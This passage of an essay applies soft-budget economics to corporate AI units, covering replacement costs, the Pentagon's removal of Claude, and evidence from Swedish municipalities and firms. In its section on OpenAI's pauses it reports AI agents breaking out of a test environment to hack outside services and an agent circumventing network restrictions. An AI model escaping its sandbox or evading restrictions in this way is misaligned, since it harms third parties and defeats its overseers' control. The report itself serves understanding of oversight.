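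Approvals raise both the switching cost and the replacement time, because somebody has to repeat the checks. *AI Assurance* (2026) advises companies to re-validate every step that uses a model whenever the model changes, and a single request may pass through five such steps. In a regulated business, an outside body might also have to repeat its certification, which the company can't speed up by hiring more engineers.

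Permissions cause a different kind of delay. Suppose the routing unit books collections through 12 carriers, and each must issue new credentials to the unit's replacement. If each carrier has a 90% chance of doing so within a week, the chance that all 12 do is only 28%. The wholesaler may also find that nobody remembers who set up the old credentials. Kim points out that providers send retirement warnings to the account that created the access key, which may belong to a contractor.

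The staff who work with the unit also have to adjust, because they have learned which of its answers to double-check. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on machines, told Scientific American that staff will keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. The replacement may therefore be worth less than the old unit for a few weeks, even if its model is better.

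### How the fallback disappears

When a company first installs an AI unit, it usually has an excellent fallback because the people who did the work are still there. Suppose the wholesaler had eight dispatchers who could route every order by hand. At the values in the worked example, stopping the unit would cost only the $2 million of switching, so the chief executive could refuse the $3 million rescue. Nobody would think of one dispatcher's departure as a decision about the unit's budget, but if the other seven could route only seven-eighths of the orders, the loss from stopping the unit would rise to $3.5 million and she would pay for the rescue. After six departures, the fallback would cover only a quarter of the orders and the loss would be $11 million.

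The fallback can shrink even if all the staff stay. If the number of orders doubles, the same eight people can route only half of them. The old routing software may stop working when a carrier changes its systems, or the company may let the licence lapse because nobody has used the software since spring.

People may also lose the skill to work without AI. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from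 28.4% to 22.4%.

The review found no other direct evidence of this kind. It cautions that the study was not randomised and covered only one country for a short time, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the procedures in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

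| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The lower part of that range overlaps with the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different things. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using AI altogether, and most had since done dozens or hundreds of procedures without it, so an early dip followed by a recovery might not show in the average. That pattern would be fairly good news for an approver, because the fallback would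 work badly at first but then improve.

AI may help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, though the study followed only six doctors.

The doctors in Poland all kept performing colonoscopies throughout. A dispatcher whose job an AI unit has taken over completely gets no practice, so their skill could fade more than the doctors' did. The wholesaler should probably still worry more that dispatchers will leave than that they will forget the job, because someone who has left can't relearn it in a fortnight.

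### Does a high share of the work make a unit indispensable?

AI companies publish figures that seem to show heavy dependence on their own models. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own count, and it has an interest in a high number because it sells Claude to programmers, but a rise this large is surely a sign of reliance.

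The share of code that Claude writes does not show what Anthropic would lose if Claude stopped writing it. Two companies could both have AI write 80% of their code and still differ greatly in how well they would cope without it. At the first, programmers write as much as they ever did, and AI has multiplied the total by five. If the AI stopped, output would return to its earlier level. At the second, the total has not changed, and programmers write four-fifths less than they used to. If those programmers have moved to other jobs, the company would be in serious trouble when the AI stopped.

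Code also remains after its author stops. A company whose coding unit shut down in October would still have all the software written by September and would lose only the additions it had expected. Its daily loss might therefore be small at first, unless something broke that only the unit could fix. Order routing, by contrast, has to be done again for each day's orders. So a unit that does 30% of a daily operation could be harder to refuse than one that writes 80% of the code.

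AI-written code can also make AI units easier to replace. In Kim's data, 43% of the code changes listed an AI coding assistant as co-author. Kim draws no conclusion from this, but if assistants speed up such changes, growing reliance on them would shorten the time needed to replace other AI units.

### Two units on one model

A company that worries about depending on one routing unit might keep a second one ready. If both run on the same model, the second unit protects the company against only some problems.

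| Why the first unit stopped | Second unit on the same model | Second unit on another model from the same provider | Second unit on another provider's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged memory or settings | Works, if it has its own | Works, if it has its own | Works, if it has its own |
| Faulty or retired model | Stops too | Works | Works |
| Ban on the provider, or a dispute with it | Stops too | Stops too | Works |

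Suppose each model is out of action on 1% of days. Two units on the same model would both be down on three or four days every year, compared with about one day in 27 years (0.01% of days) for two units on unrelated models. An approver who counted a second unit on the same model as a full fallback would badly underestimate her loss when the model was at fault.

Retiring one model can affect many users at once. Casey and colleagues say that Verint loses a model about every 12 months and must then move every product built on it. OpenAI scheduled six models or model families, including GPT-4 and o1, to shut down on a single day, 23 October 2026. Kim found that in the week after three Claude models were shut down, developers published 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week before. The increase was only about twofold for an OpenAI service whose shutdown was announced a year ahead. These fixes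 came from many separate projects, whereas inside one company the same few engineers would have to repair all the units in turn, without their coding assistant if it ran on the retired model.

A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can ignore its developer's retirement dates, but it is still exposed to a fault in the model or a legal ban on using it. Few projects spread the risk. In Kim's data, 8% of those that named a new model moved to another provider, and 16% added a second provider alongside the first. About 3% of the changes were in code that already had a layer for switching between models. These changes were small but no less likely to come after the shutdown, so being able to switch apparently helped little unless someone was tracking the retirement dates.

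### Signs that a unit is becoming indispensable

Most of these changes leave traces that an approver can check without understanding how the model works.

- Fewer people have done the job by hand in the past three months, or the same number now face much more work than they could handle.
- The company deletes its original records and keeps only the unit's own notes.
- Nobody has a set of tests that could show whether another model does the job acceptably. Only 4.5% of the code changes Kim studied mentioned such tests.
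- The model's name appears in many places. About a quarter of the changes in Kim's data had to alter it in three files or more.
- The unit holds credentials that no current employee knows how to reissue.
- Other units have started to use its output, especially if their managers never told anyone.
- Failures no longer cause complaints. This can look like reliability, but 8% of the genuine migrations in Kim's hand-checked sample involved silent failures. In one, an application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because its model no longer existed. If nobody can tell when a unit has stopped working, nobody is in a position to take over from it.
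- Each change of model takes longer than the last. At Tursio, the time fell from months to weeks. If it rises instead, the unit is collecting memory, permissions and special cases faster than its engineers are learning to move them.

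## What has happened when someone cut off an AI system in use?

On 27 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, gave his department six months to stop using Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Claude was then the main model on the department's classified networks. The timing was unusually bad, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

Cases that reach the news probably make refusal look easier than it is. An approver who would lose too much by refusing usually extends the budget, and companies rarely announce that. We can't use public cases to estimate how often approvers refuse, but they give some idea of how long a refusal takes and what people do to soften it.

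### What was the Pentagon refusing?

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, talks broke down over two exceptions the company had requested: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth also designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in military work. The government normally reserves that label for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

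This was a dispute about terms of use, not about an AI unit asking for a bigger budget. The department would presumably have gone on paying for Claude if Anthropic had dropped the two exceptions. The case is relevant because an approver then said that a system must stop, and the organisation had to manage without it.

The comparison between the loss from refusing, *L*, and the cost of giving in, *C*, also depends on what the dispute is about. For the wholesaler, *C* was a sum of money, while for Hegseth, giving in meant accepting a supplier's limits on what the military did with its software. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes the department as saying that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". An official who feels that strongly may put *C* far above the $200 million contract that Anthropic had announced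 in July 2025. The refusal could then be credible even if losing Claude did serious harm, so it doesn't show that the department could easily do without Claude.

Hegseth may also have had other suppliers in mind, just as an approver might accept a large loss on one unit because the managers of several others are watching. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on a parallel designation, rejected the claim of retaliation, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports.

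### Six months' notice, with exemptions

Giving notice made the refusal much less disruptive, because the Pentagon could test replacements while Claude was still running. In the first week of March, the military was still using Claude to help identify targets in Iran. Anthropic also wanted an orderly handover. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools in the middle of major combat.

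The department had declared the designation "effective immediately" but kept using the system it had just called a risk. Cutting the system off immediately would have been a much harder test of whether the department could refuse.

In March, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed a memo that allowed some use of Claude to continue after the six-month deadline. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* quotes the conditions that the work be "mission-critical" and that "no viable alternative exists". An office that wanted an exemption had to send senior leaders a plan for managing the risk. The memo also gave priority to removing Claude from highly sensitive systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence.

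The condition is close to a definition of an indispensable unit, but an office has some control over whether it has an alternative. An office that did nothing in the spring could truthfully report in August that no alternative existed, and so keep the claim to an exemption that it would have lost by building a replacement. The required risk plan and senior approval presumably discouraged this by making an exemption tedious to get.

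Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests". It is not clear how many offices applied or how many waivers the department granted.

Contractors had 180 days to certify that they had stopped using Anthropic's products. Turner said most vendors would find it very hard to certify this for their whole supply chain. A contractor might not know, for example, whether an open-source component contained code from Anthropic. In the terms of the test, the department did not know its spillover, *w*, when it decided to refuse. It did not order contractors to report how much they relied on Claude until the phase-out.

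Some contractors expected little trouble. Lockheed Martin told reporters that it foresaw "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Lockheed had reasons to say this to an important customer, but if the statement was true, the order disrupted Lockheed far less than the Pentagon.

### The people who had to remove it

In the models, the unit stops when the funder refuses, but at the Pentagon those who had to remove Claude often relied on it, and many did not want to remove it. In a Reuters report carried by Military Times, one contractor said that career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

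Some staff were slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. Developers complained that switching to new agents would mean losing the ones they had built to search large amounts of data. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Officials and contractors debated whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

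Others complied. One official, who thought the change wasteful, explained that "no one wants to end their career over this". Staff had gone back to doing some of Claude's work by hand, and more slowly, such as querying large datasets with Excel.

Hegseth had the authority to refuse and seems to have been willing to, but his refusal depended on the effort of people who expected it to lapse. If they were right, any work on a replacement would be wasted, so it made sense for them to wait. Their waiting also made a reversal more likely, because it left the department with fewer alternatives as the deadline approached. Kornai's *p* could therefore matter even when nobody is asking for money. Here it would be the probability that users assign to the old system surviving.

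### Were the estimates of replacement time right?

Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. Another contractor expected recertification to take months. The department announced it had stopped using Claude after a little over seven months, well under Saunders's range.

He may have been too pessimistic, or some of the changes may not have needed full certification. The department was also in a hurry, and the threat to people's careers probably sped up the paperwork. An approver can't tell much from one case, but it is a reason for some caution about estimates from people who work with the system. If Hegseth had accepted the 18-month estimate, he might have decided that refusing was impossible.

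Arranging a replacement for Claude was faster than putting one into use. OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude with ChatGPT on classified networks within hours of Hegseth's order, and later had to amend it. More than three months later, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Opinions of the substitutes also changed. In the spring, one contractor called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was saying that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael was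 defending his department's policy, so he had an incentive to praise the replacements. But the models had changed in the meantime, and an approver who can wait six months benefits because a substitute that was inadequate at first may have become good enough.

Another official told Vincent that they could do four hours of work on government systems in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official attributed the difference to restrictions on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which did not allow users to do things like build agents or connect the model to an inbox. The anecdote is therefore mostly evidence about permissions, and a better model would not have helped much.

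No public figure exists for what the change cost the department overall. Saunders called the cost of replacement "substantial" and said productivity was also lost, but he gave no amount.

### When did the Pentagon stop using Claude?

The six months ended on 27 August, the same day Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case, though the other designation remained in force. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

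On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld that other designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The ruling let the Pentagon continue to exclude Claude, and must also have discouraged anyone still hoping that a court would bring Claude back.

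Ten days later, on 5 October, the department said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk received the same statement. The department was then 39 days past its deadline.

The reports conflict over Maven Smart System, a platform run by Palantir that the military uses to organise intelligence and identify targets. Maven matters most here because Claude was deeply built into it. Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to create many of the platform's prompts and workflows, so removing Claude meant rebuilding parts of the software.

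Michael said in September that all work on Maven had moved "months ago". But in a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, several people familiar with the matter said the department had still been using Claude in the week before the 5 October statement. They said it was helping with research, intelligence and military operations against Iran, and several described it as part of Maven. One said that Pentagon employees had used Claude "throughout the whole period of the controversy". The department issued its statement only after the BBC asked about this.

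Both accounts could be largely true. The BBC's sources said Claude was in use somewhere in the department until about the end of September, which fits with Michael's remaining 10%, but they didn't clearly say when it was last used in Maven. Officials may also count a workflow as moved once it has a new model, even if some analysts still use the old one. But Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told the BBC that Claude would have been difficult to remove from Maven quickly. She took the long delay as evidence that such systems "are not just plug and play".

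The dispute makes little difference to the estimated replacement time. The department was still testing replacements on 8 June, so even by Michael's account the change in Maven probably took more than three months. If the BBC's sources were right that Claude stayed there until late September, it took about seven months. Both are far longer than the 30 days in the wholesaler's example.

Michael's 90% figure is harder to interpret. He gave the figure 195 days after Hegseth's order, and the department announced the end 25 days later. If both claims are accurate, the last tenth of the work moved at nearly the same daily rate as the rest, which is a little surprising because people usually leave the hardest jobs until last. But he did not explain what he was counting. If he was counting systems, a minor database tool would count as much as a targeting platform.

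### Has the refusal lasted?

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former national security officials supported the request a week later. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision before finding reasons for it. In mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described the challenge as unresolved.

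On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and added that it was not using Claude for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. This is narrower than the October statement, since he could have said no if the department had stopped completely, but he may only have been speaking loosely.

Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, may prove to be an exception. In May, Michael called it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, and the former officials' brief also cites the Pentagon's continued interest in it. If the department uses Mythos while excluding Anthropic's other models, it will have kept the only one for which it had not found a substitute.

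### OpenAI's two pauses

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped some of its own work for safety reasons. The first pause came after AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. The second came after an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on 20 September.

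| | July and August | September |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Research jobs that could run code or reach the internet; some training of the latest models | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| What continued | Products for customers and other research | Apparently, service to customers |
| When work resumed | Some training after two weeks; the largest run on 28 August | 1 October |

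This training was mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that after the July incident the company soon opened a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed its research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It prioritized safety research. Smaller-scale training continued while the largest planned run was on hold, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

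OpenAI could do this because it could stop one job without stopping the others, which is harder when they share credentials.

The September pause covered more work but ended sooner. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company as saying it first stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length as 11 days, counted from the incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the decision to halt development to 25 September. If the wider pause began then, it lasted about six days.

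The scope of the pause is also not completely clear. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned all "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, meaning any use of those models with access to tools, which could include customers' work. But it later said it had resumed *internal* inference, which suggests that customers kept their access throughout.

An approver would probably find it harder to refuse an AI unit than OpenAI found it to pause its training, because nobody outside the research teams needed the paused work that day. A company that stops training a model for two weeks gets the model about two weeks later than planned. It loses whatever it would have earned from having the model sooner, and perhaps some ground to competitors. Its customers can still use the existing product during the pause, whereas stopping order routing for two weeks would keep orders from going out.

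OpenAI also chose how long to wait. It didn't need a replacement for the paused work, because it could restart the original whenever it judged the safeguards good enough. A temporary refusal like this is much easier to make credible than a permanent one, but it is much less useful against a unit whose costs keep rising.

One refusal was permanent. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that had got around its restrictions in September. OpenAI had other models in development, so this was presumably the easiest thing on the list to give up.

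The pauses were still costly. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no sum. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. At that rate, similar monitoring would add as much as $180,000 to the order-routing unit's yearly budget of $900,000. A unit paused for good reasons may therefore cost more when it resumes, and the approver will have to decide whether the increase is a reasonable cost of safety or another rescue.

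It was easier for OpenAI to stop because lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and carrying on as normal after a public hacking incident would also have harmed the company. An approver faces no such pressure when an AI unit is merely over budget.

OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart. Condon quotes its promise to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, outsiders had little way of knowing whether training was still paused. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that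 evaluate AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, but had not verified the company's fixes.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o twice

OpenAI's handling of an older model, GPT-4o, looks more like a soft budget constraint, because the company announced it would stop providing the model and then paid to keep it running.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users objected. Some had built their work around the older model, and others had become attached to its warmer manner. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could have it back, and it returned to their menus within the week.

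OpenAI had a replacement ready on the day it withdrew GPT-4o and thought the new model was better, so by its own standards it had no need to rescue the old one. Under the test, the replacement time was zero, so the loss from refusing should have been small. But OpenAI had judged GPT-5 by what it could do, while the users who complained were judging it by what they had liked about GPT-4o. If enough of them had cancelled their subscriptions, the company would have lost money whether or not they were right about the models.

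A company that cuts off an internal AI unit could make the same mistake. The engineers might report that the new system passes every test while the sales staff still refuse to work with it. An approver should ask the people who use the unit before assuming a fallback covers their work.

Bringing GPT-4o back was fairly cheap, since OpenAI already had the model and knew how to run it. The reversal was partial, because people on the free plan did not get the model back. Software developers had never lost access to it, because the withdrawal applied only to ChatGPT.

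Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o again. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, about two weeks later. It said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI removed the model.

The obvious explanation is that far fewer people depended on the model by then, so OpenAI had less to lose by refusing them. The 0.1% figure is weak evidence for this because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only to subscribers, and most ChatGPT users don't pay. A figure for subscribers alone would have been more informative. Still, OpenAI had spent six months moving people to newer models, so those who could switch easily had time to do it.

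The first reversal also gave users a reason to expect a second, since their protest had worked within a day. But OpenAI had given in that August when the loss looked large, and it refused in February when the loss looked small.

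## How do units behave once they expect to be funded?

Kornai predicted that managers who expect a rescue would try less hard to save money, respond weakly to prices, keep asking for more inputs, and focus more on the ministry than on their customers. Economists have since tested parts of this on towns, hospitals and factories. There is much less evidence on AI units, which can also overspend for reasons unrelated to expecting a rescue.

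### What an expected rescue does to prices

Suppose the order-routing unit can run on either of two models. The better one costs 8 cents more per order and finds routes that save 3 cents more in carrier fees. With a hard budget, the head of logistics will choose the cheaper model. But if he thinks there is a probability *p* that the chief executive will cover an overrun, and he doesn't expect to be blamed for it, his unit's expected extra cost is 8 × (1 − *p*) cents. He will choose the better model if *p* is above 62.5%.

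The most he would pay for the better model's 3 cents of savings is 3 / (1 − *p*) cents.

| Chance of rescue, *p* | Highest extra price he would pay per order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 cents |
| 50% | 6 cents |
| 75% | 12 cents |
| 90% | 30 cents |
| 100% | Any price |

If the supplier doubled the extra charge from 8 cents to 16, a manager with *p* at 75% would switch to the cheaper model, while one with *p* at 90% would carry on as before, which is what a weak response to prices means. Demand for inputs grows for the same reason, since many uses of computing that aren't worth their full price are worth a tenth of it.

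An expected rescue also changes how managers spend their time. Suppose the head of logistics could spend a day working on the unit's prompts, which would save $5,000, or on a presentation that raises the chance of a $300,000 rescue by three percentage points, which is worth $9,000 to the unit. He will work on the presentation. If the chief executive were certain to refuse or to pay, the presentation would be worth nothing, so lobbying should be heaviest when managers think her decision could go either way.

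### How soft budgets cause shortages

Kornai's account of shortage concerned whole economies, but shortage can arise the same way inside a company with a fixed amount of computing. Suppose ten AI units share 1,000 hours of computing a day, and the company sets an internal price at which demand equals supply. Units with hard budgets each spend $100 a day, so they get fewer hours when the price rises, while units with soft budgets each take 150 hours a day at any price.

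| Units with soft budgets | Price per hour | Hours for each hard-budget unit | Daily bill for each soft-budget unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | 100 | – |
| 3 | $1.27 | 79 | $191 |
| 5 | $2.00 | 50 | $300 |
| 6 | $4.00 | 25 | $600 |
| 7 | No price is high enough | – | – |

When six units have soft budgets, the other four each lose three-quarters of their computing, though their own behaviour hasn't changed. When seven do, those seven demand a total of 1,050 hours, more than the company has, so it has to ration by some means other than price.

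Most companies probably don't set internal prices this carefully. If the price stays at $1 and five units have soft budgets, they want 1,250 hours altogether, and somebody has to wait. Managers who have waited once may start to reserve more hours than they need, which makes the shortage worse. Managers who kept to their budgets may also decide that doing so was a mistake.

A company can avoid the shortage by renting more computing, which increases its bill. It can't as easily hire more engineers to repair the units or more people to check their work. So a company with plenty of computing could still have a long queue for review.

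### Swedish municipalities

The best tests of how expectations affect behavior come from Swedish local government. Before 1993, municipalities could apply every year for grants to cover their deficits. The central government made 1,408 of these discretionary grants between 1979 and 1992, about 100 a year among fewer than 300 municipalities. Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, estimated that going from a hard to a soft budget raised a municipality's debt by more than 20% on average, or about 3.5% of total personal income.

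Comparing municipalities that received grants with those that didn't isn't enough to show that expecting a grant leads to more debt. The government gave grants to municipalities in trouble, which would have had more debt anyway. The theory is also about municipalities' expectations, which don't appear in any accounts.

*An Empirical Approach for Evaluating Soft Budget Constraints* (Pettersson-Lidbom and Dahlberg, 2003), an earlier version of the research, explains how to get round this. It assumes that municipalities form sensible expectations from what they have seen, so their own past bailouts and those of other municipalities can stand in for *p*. The researchers then used an instrumental variable method to test whether debt rose with the part of the expectation that this history predicts.

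A study of 286 municipalities and 1,697 bailouts between 1974 and 1992 found that a municipality certain of a bailout because of its own history had 6 to 10% more debt than one that expected none. Bailouts of geographical neighbours had roughly four times as large an effect. One possible reason is that a municipality's own bailout also gives it money to repay debt, which hides some of the effect, whereas a neighbour's bailout only shows it that bailouts happen.

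But neighbouring municipalities can also face the same economic shocks. If a large regional employer closes, several may need grants and borrow more, even if none has learned anything from the others. The method works only if past bailouts affect debt solely through expectations, or if the researchers have controlled for everything else. The estimates also range from 6% to about 40% depending on the version and the source of the expectation, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

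If the result carries over to companies, a chief executive who rescues one AI unit should worry more about the managers of the other units than about the manager of the one she rescued. The others have received no money, but they have learned from the rescue that they can expect one too.

### A rescue that didn't seem to do harm

A later Swedish programme had a different result. In 1999 the government offered extra money to municipalities that would struggle to meet a new balanced-budget law. It admitted 36 of the 59 that applied. Each had to make agreed cost cuts and balance its operating budget before receiving the full grant, which averaged 4% of a year's costs. Ten met the conditions in 2001 and another 24 in 2002. The last two had to wait until 2004 for the rest of their money.

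Dietrichson and Ellegård (2012), in *Assist or Desist?*, followed the municipalities for about a decade after the programme began. They compared each one with a "synthetic" municipality, a weighted mixture of places outside the programme with similar earlier costs and circumstances. In their preferred estimates, the municipalities that received grants cut their costs permanently and ran larger surpluses in most later years. About a third of them accounted for the average cost reduction, and only two seem to have increased their costs.

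The evidence for the improvement is weaker than the evidence that the programme did no harm. The synthetic comparisons rely heavily on neighbours of the rescued municipalities, and these neighbours may have started to expect help themselves. When the researchers excluded them, the improvement was no longer statistically significant, though the comparisons also fitted much less well. None of the estimates suggested that the programme had made the rescued municipalities less disciplined.

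Dietrichson and Ellegård think the conditions made another rescue less attractive. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, this means the conditions reduced *Bp*, the manager's private benefit from being rescued. A head of logistics who gets his $300,000 only after a miserable month of moving orders to a cheaper model may not want to repeat the experience.

However, the Swedish grants were not last-minute rescues. The government could withhold the money for years because schools and care homes stayed open while the municipalities worked on their budgets. An order-routing unit with an empty account can't wait that long, so the chief executive would do better to impose such conditions in April, when the overspending first shows, than in October.

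### Hospitals that didn't respond to money

Mark Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) compared public and private hospitals that faced the same change in incentives. Around 1990, California began paying hospitals extra for treating poor patients if they treated enough of them. Private hospitals responded by taking more of the profitable poor patients, many of whom had previously gone to public hospitals. Non-profit private hospitals responded as strongly as for-profit ones, while public hospitals hardly responded.

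Duggan attributed the difference to the public hospitals' soft budgets. When these hospitals received more from the programme, the local governments that owned them cut their support by nearly the same amount. The owners covered losses and took back gains, so the hospitals had little reason to pursue the money.

A company can weaken an AI unit's incentive to save even if it never pays for a rescue. If the chief executive cuts next year's budget by whatever the unit saves this year, the unit's manager gains nothing from saving, and his behavior will look just like that of a manager who expects a rescue. The chief executive could fix this by letting the unit keep some of its savings. Stricter limits on overruns wouldn't fix it, because they only affect the expectation of a rescue.

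Duggan's study has a clearer source of variation than most, because the state changed the payments for all hospitals at once. But public and private hospitals differ in other ways, such as their duties to patients and how easily they can turn people away. The private hospitals' behaviour was not ideal either. Duggan found no sign that the extra public spending had improved the health of the poor.

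### Surplus staff and loss-making factories

If a firm's budget is hard, losses should force it to cut waste. Li and Liang (1998), in *Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint*, checked this with data on Chinese enterprises during the reform period. Among firms that lost money, non-production workers, investments with below-average returns and excessive bonuses all contributed significantly to the losses. Li and Liang found no evidence that firms reduced any of these in response.

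The three kinds of waste correspond to different explanations of softness. Surplus staff suggest political influence, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model. Poor investments suggest lenders who lack information or can't commit themselves, and excessive bonuses suggest that insiders control the firm. Li and Liang concluded that their findings supported all three explanations. An approver looking at an overspending AI unit might also find signs of several causes at once, such as agents nobody needs, a project nobody would have approved knowingly, and a generous bonus for the manager.

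The collapse of communism gave researchers many more firms to study. Djankov and Murrell (2002), in *Enterprise Restructuring in Transition*, reviewed studies of what made these firms change, which generally pointed to more restructuring where budgets were harder. Carlin, Fries and colleagues (2001), in *Competition and enterprise performance in transition economies*, also found that soft budgets had a broadly negative effect on restructuring and performance. They used a survey of 3,300 firms in 25 countries and measured performance by growth in sales and in sales per employee over three years.

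These results are hard to interpret because bad performance can cause rescues. Suppose 20 out of 100 firms lose their main customer and the state rescues all 20. The rescued firms will have worse sales growth than the other 80 even if no firm behaved differently because it expected help. Combining many studies makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove a bias that the studies share.

Harder budgets may also improve only some kinds of behaviour. Coricelli and Djankov, in *Hardened Budgets and Enterprise Restructuring*, studied more than 4,000 Romanian firms between 1992 and 1995 and found that those facing harder budgets shed workers. In their model, a hard budget makes a firm cut costs, but the firm needs outside finance for more ambitious changes, such as developing new products. Similarly, a strict limit may lead the head of logistics to use a cheaper model, but he might need extra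 money to redesign the unit so that it works well with that model. A chief executive who refuses all requests would block this kind of investment as well as waste.

### Do profitable divisions support weak ones?

Companies with several divisions resemble Kornai's economy in that the head office collects money from some divisions and gives it to others. Economists call this an internal capital market. It is the closest setting to a company with several AI units, because the head office usually has complete authority over the budgets.

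Owen Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) examined how oil companies invested after the price of oil collapsed in 1986. The companies cut investment, relative to the rest of each industry, even in businesses that the oil price did not directly affect. The cuts were concentrated in divisions that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before, which suggests that oil profits had been supporting those divisions and that the support stopped when the profits fell.

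Hyun-Han Shin and René Stulz, in *Are Internal Capital Markets Efficient?* (1998), found that a division's investment depended partly on other divisions' cash flow, but much more on its own. Divisions with the best opportunities got no priority for other divisions' cash, although a head office that moved money to wherever it would earn most should have favoured them.

*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, 2000) explains how a weak division can get too much capital, with an argument that resembles Kornai's point about managers' attention. A manager can spend time on productive work or on improving his bargaining position with the chief executive. The manager of a weak division gives up less by neglecting productive work, so he bargains more. The chief executive has to give him something to keep him, and since she is spending the shareholders' money,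 she may prefer enlarging his investment budget to paying him cash.

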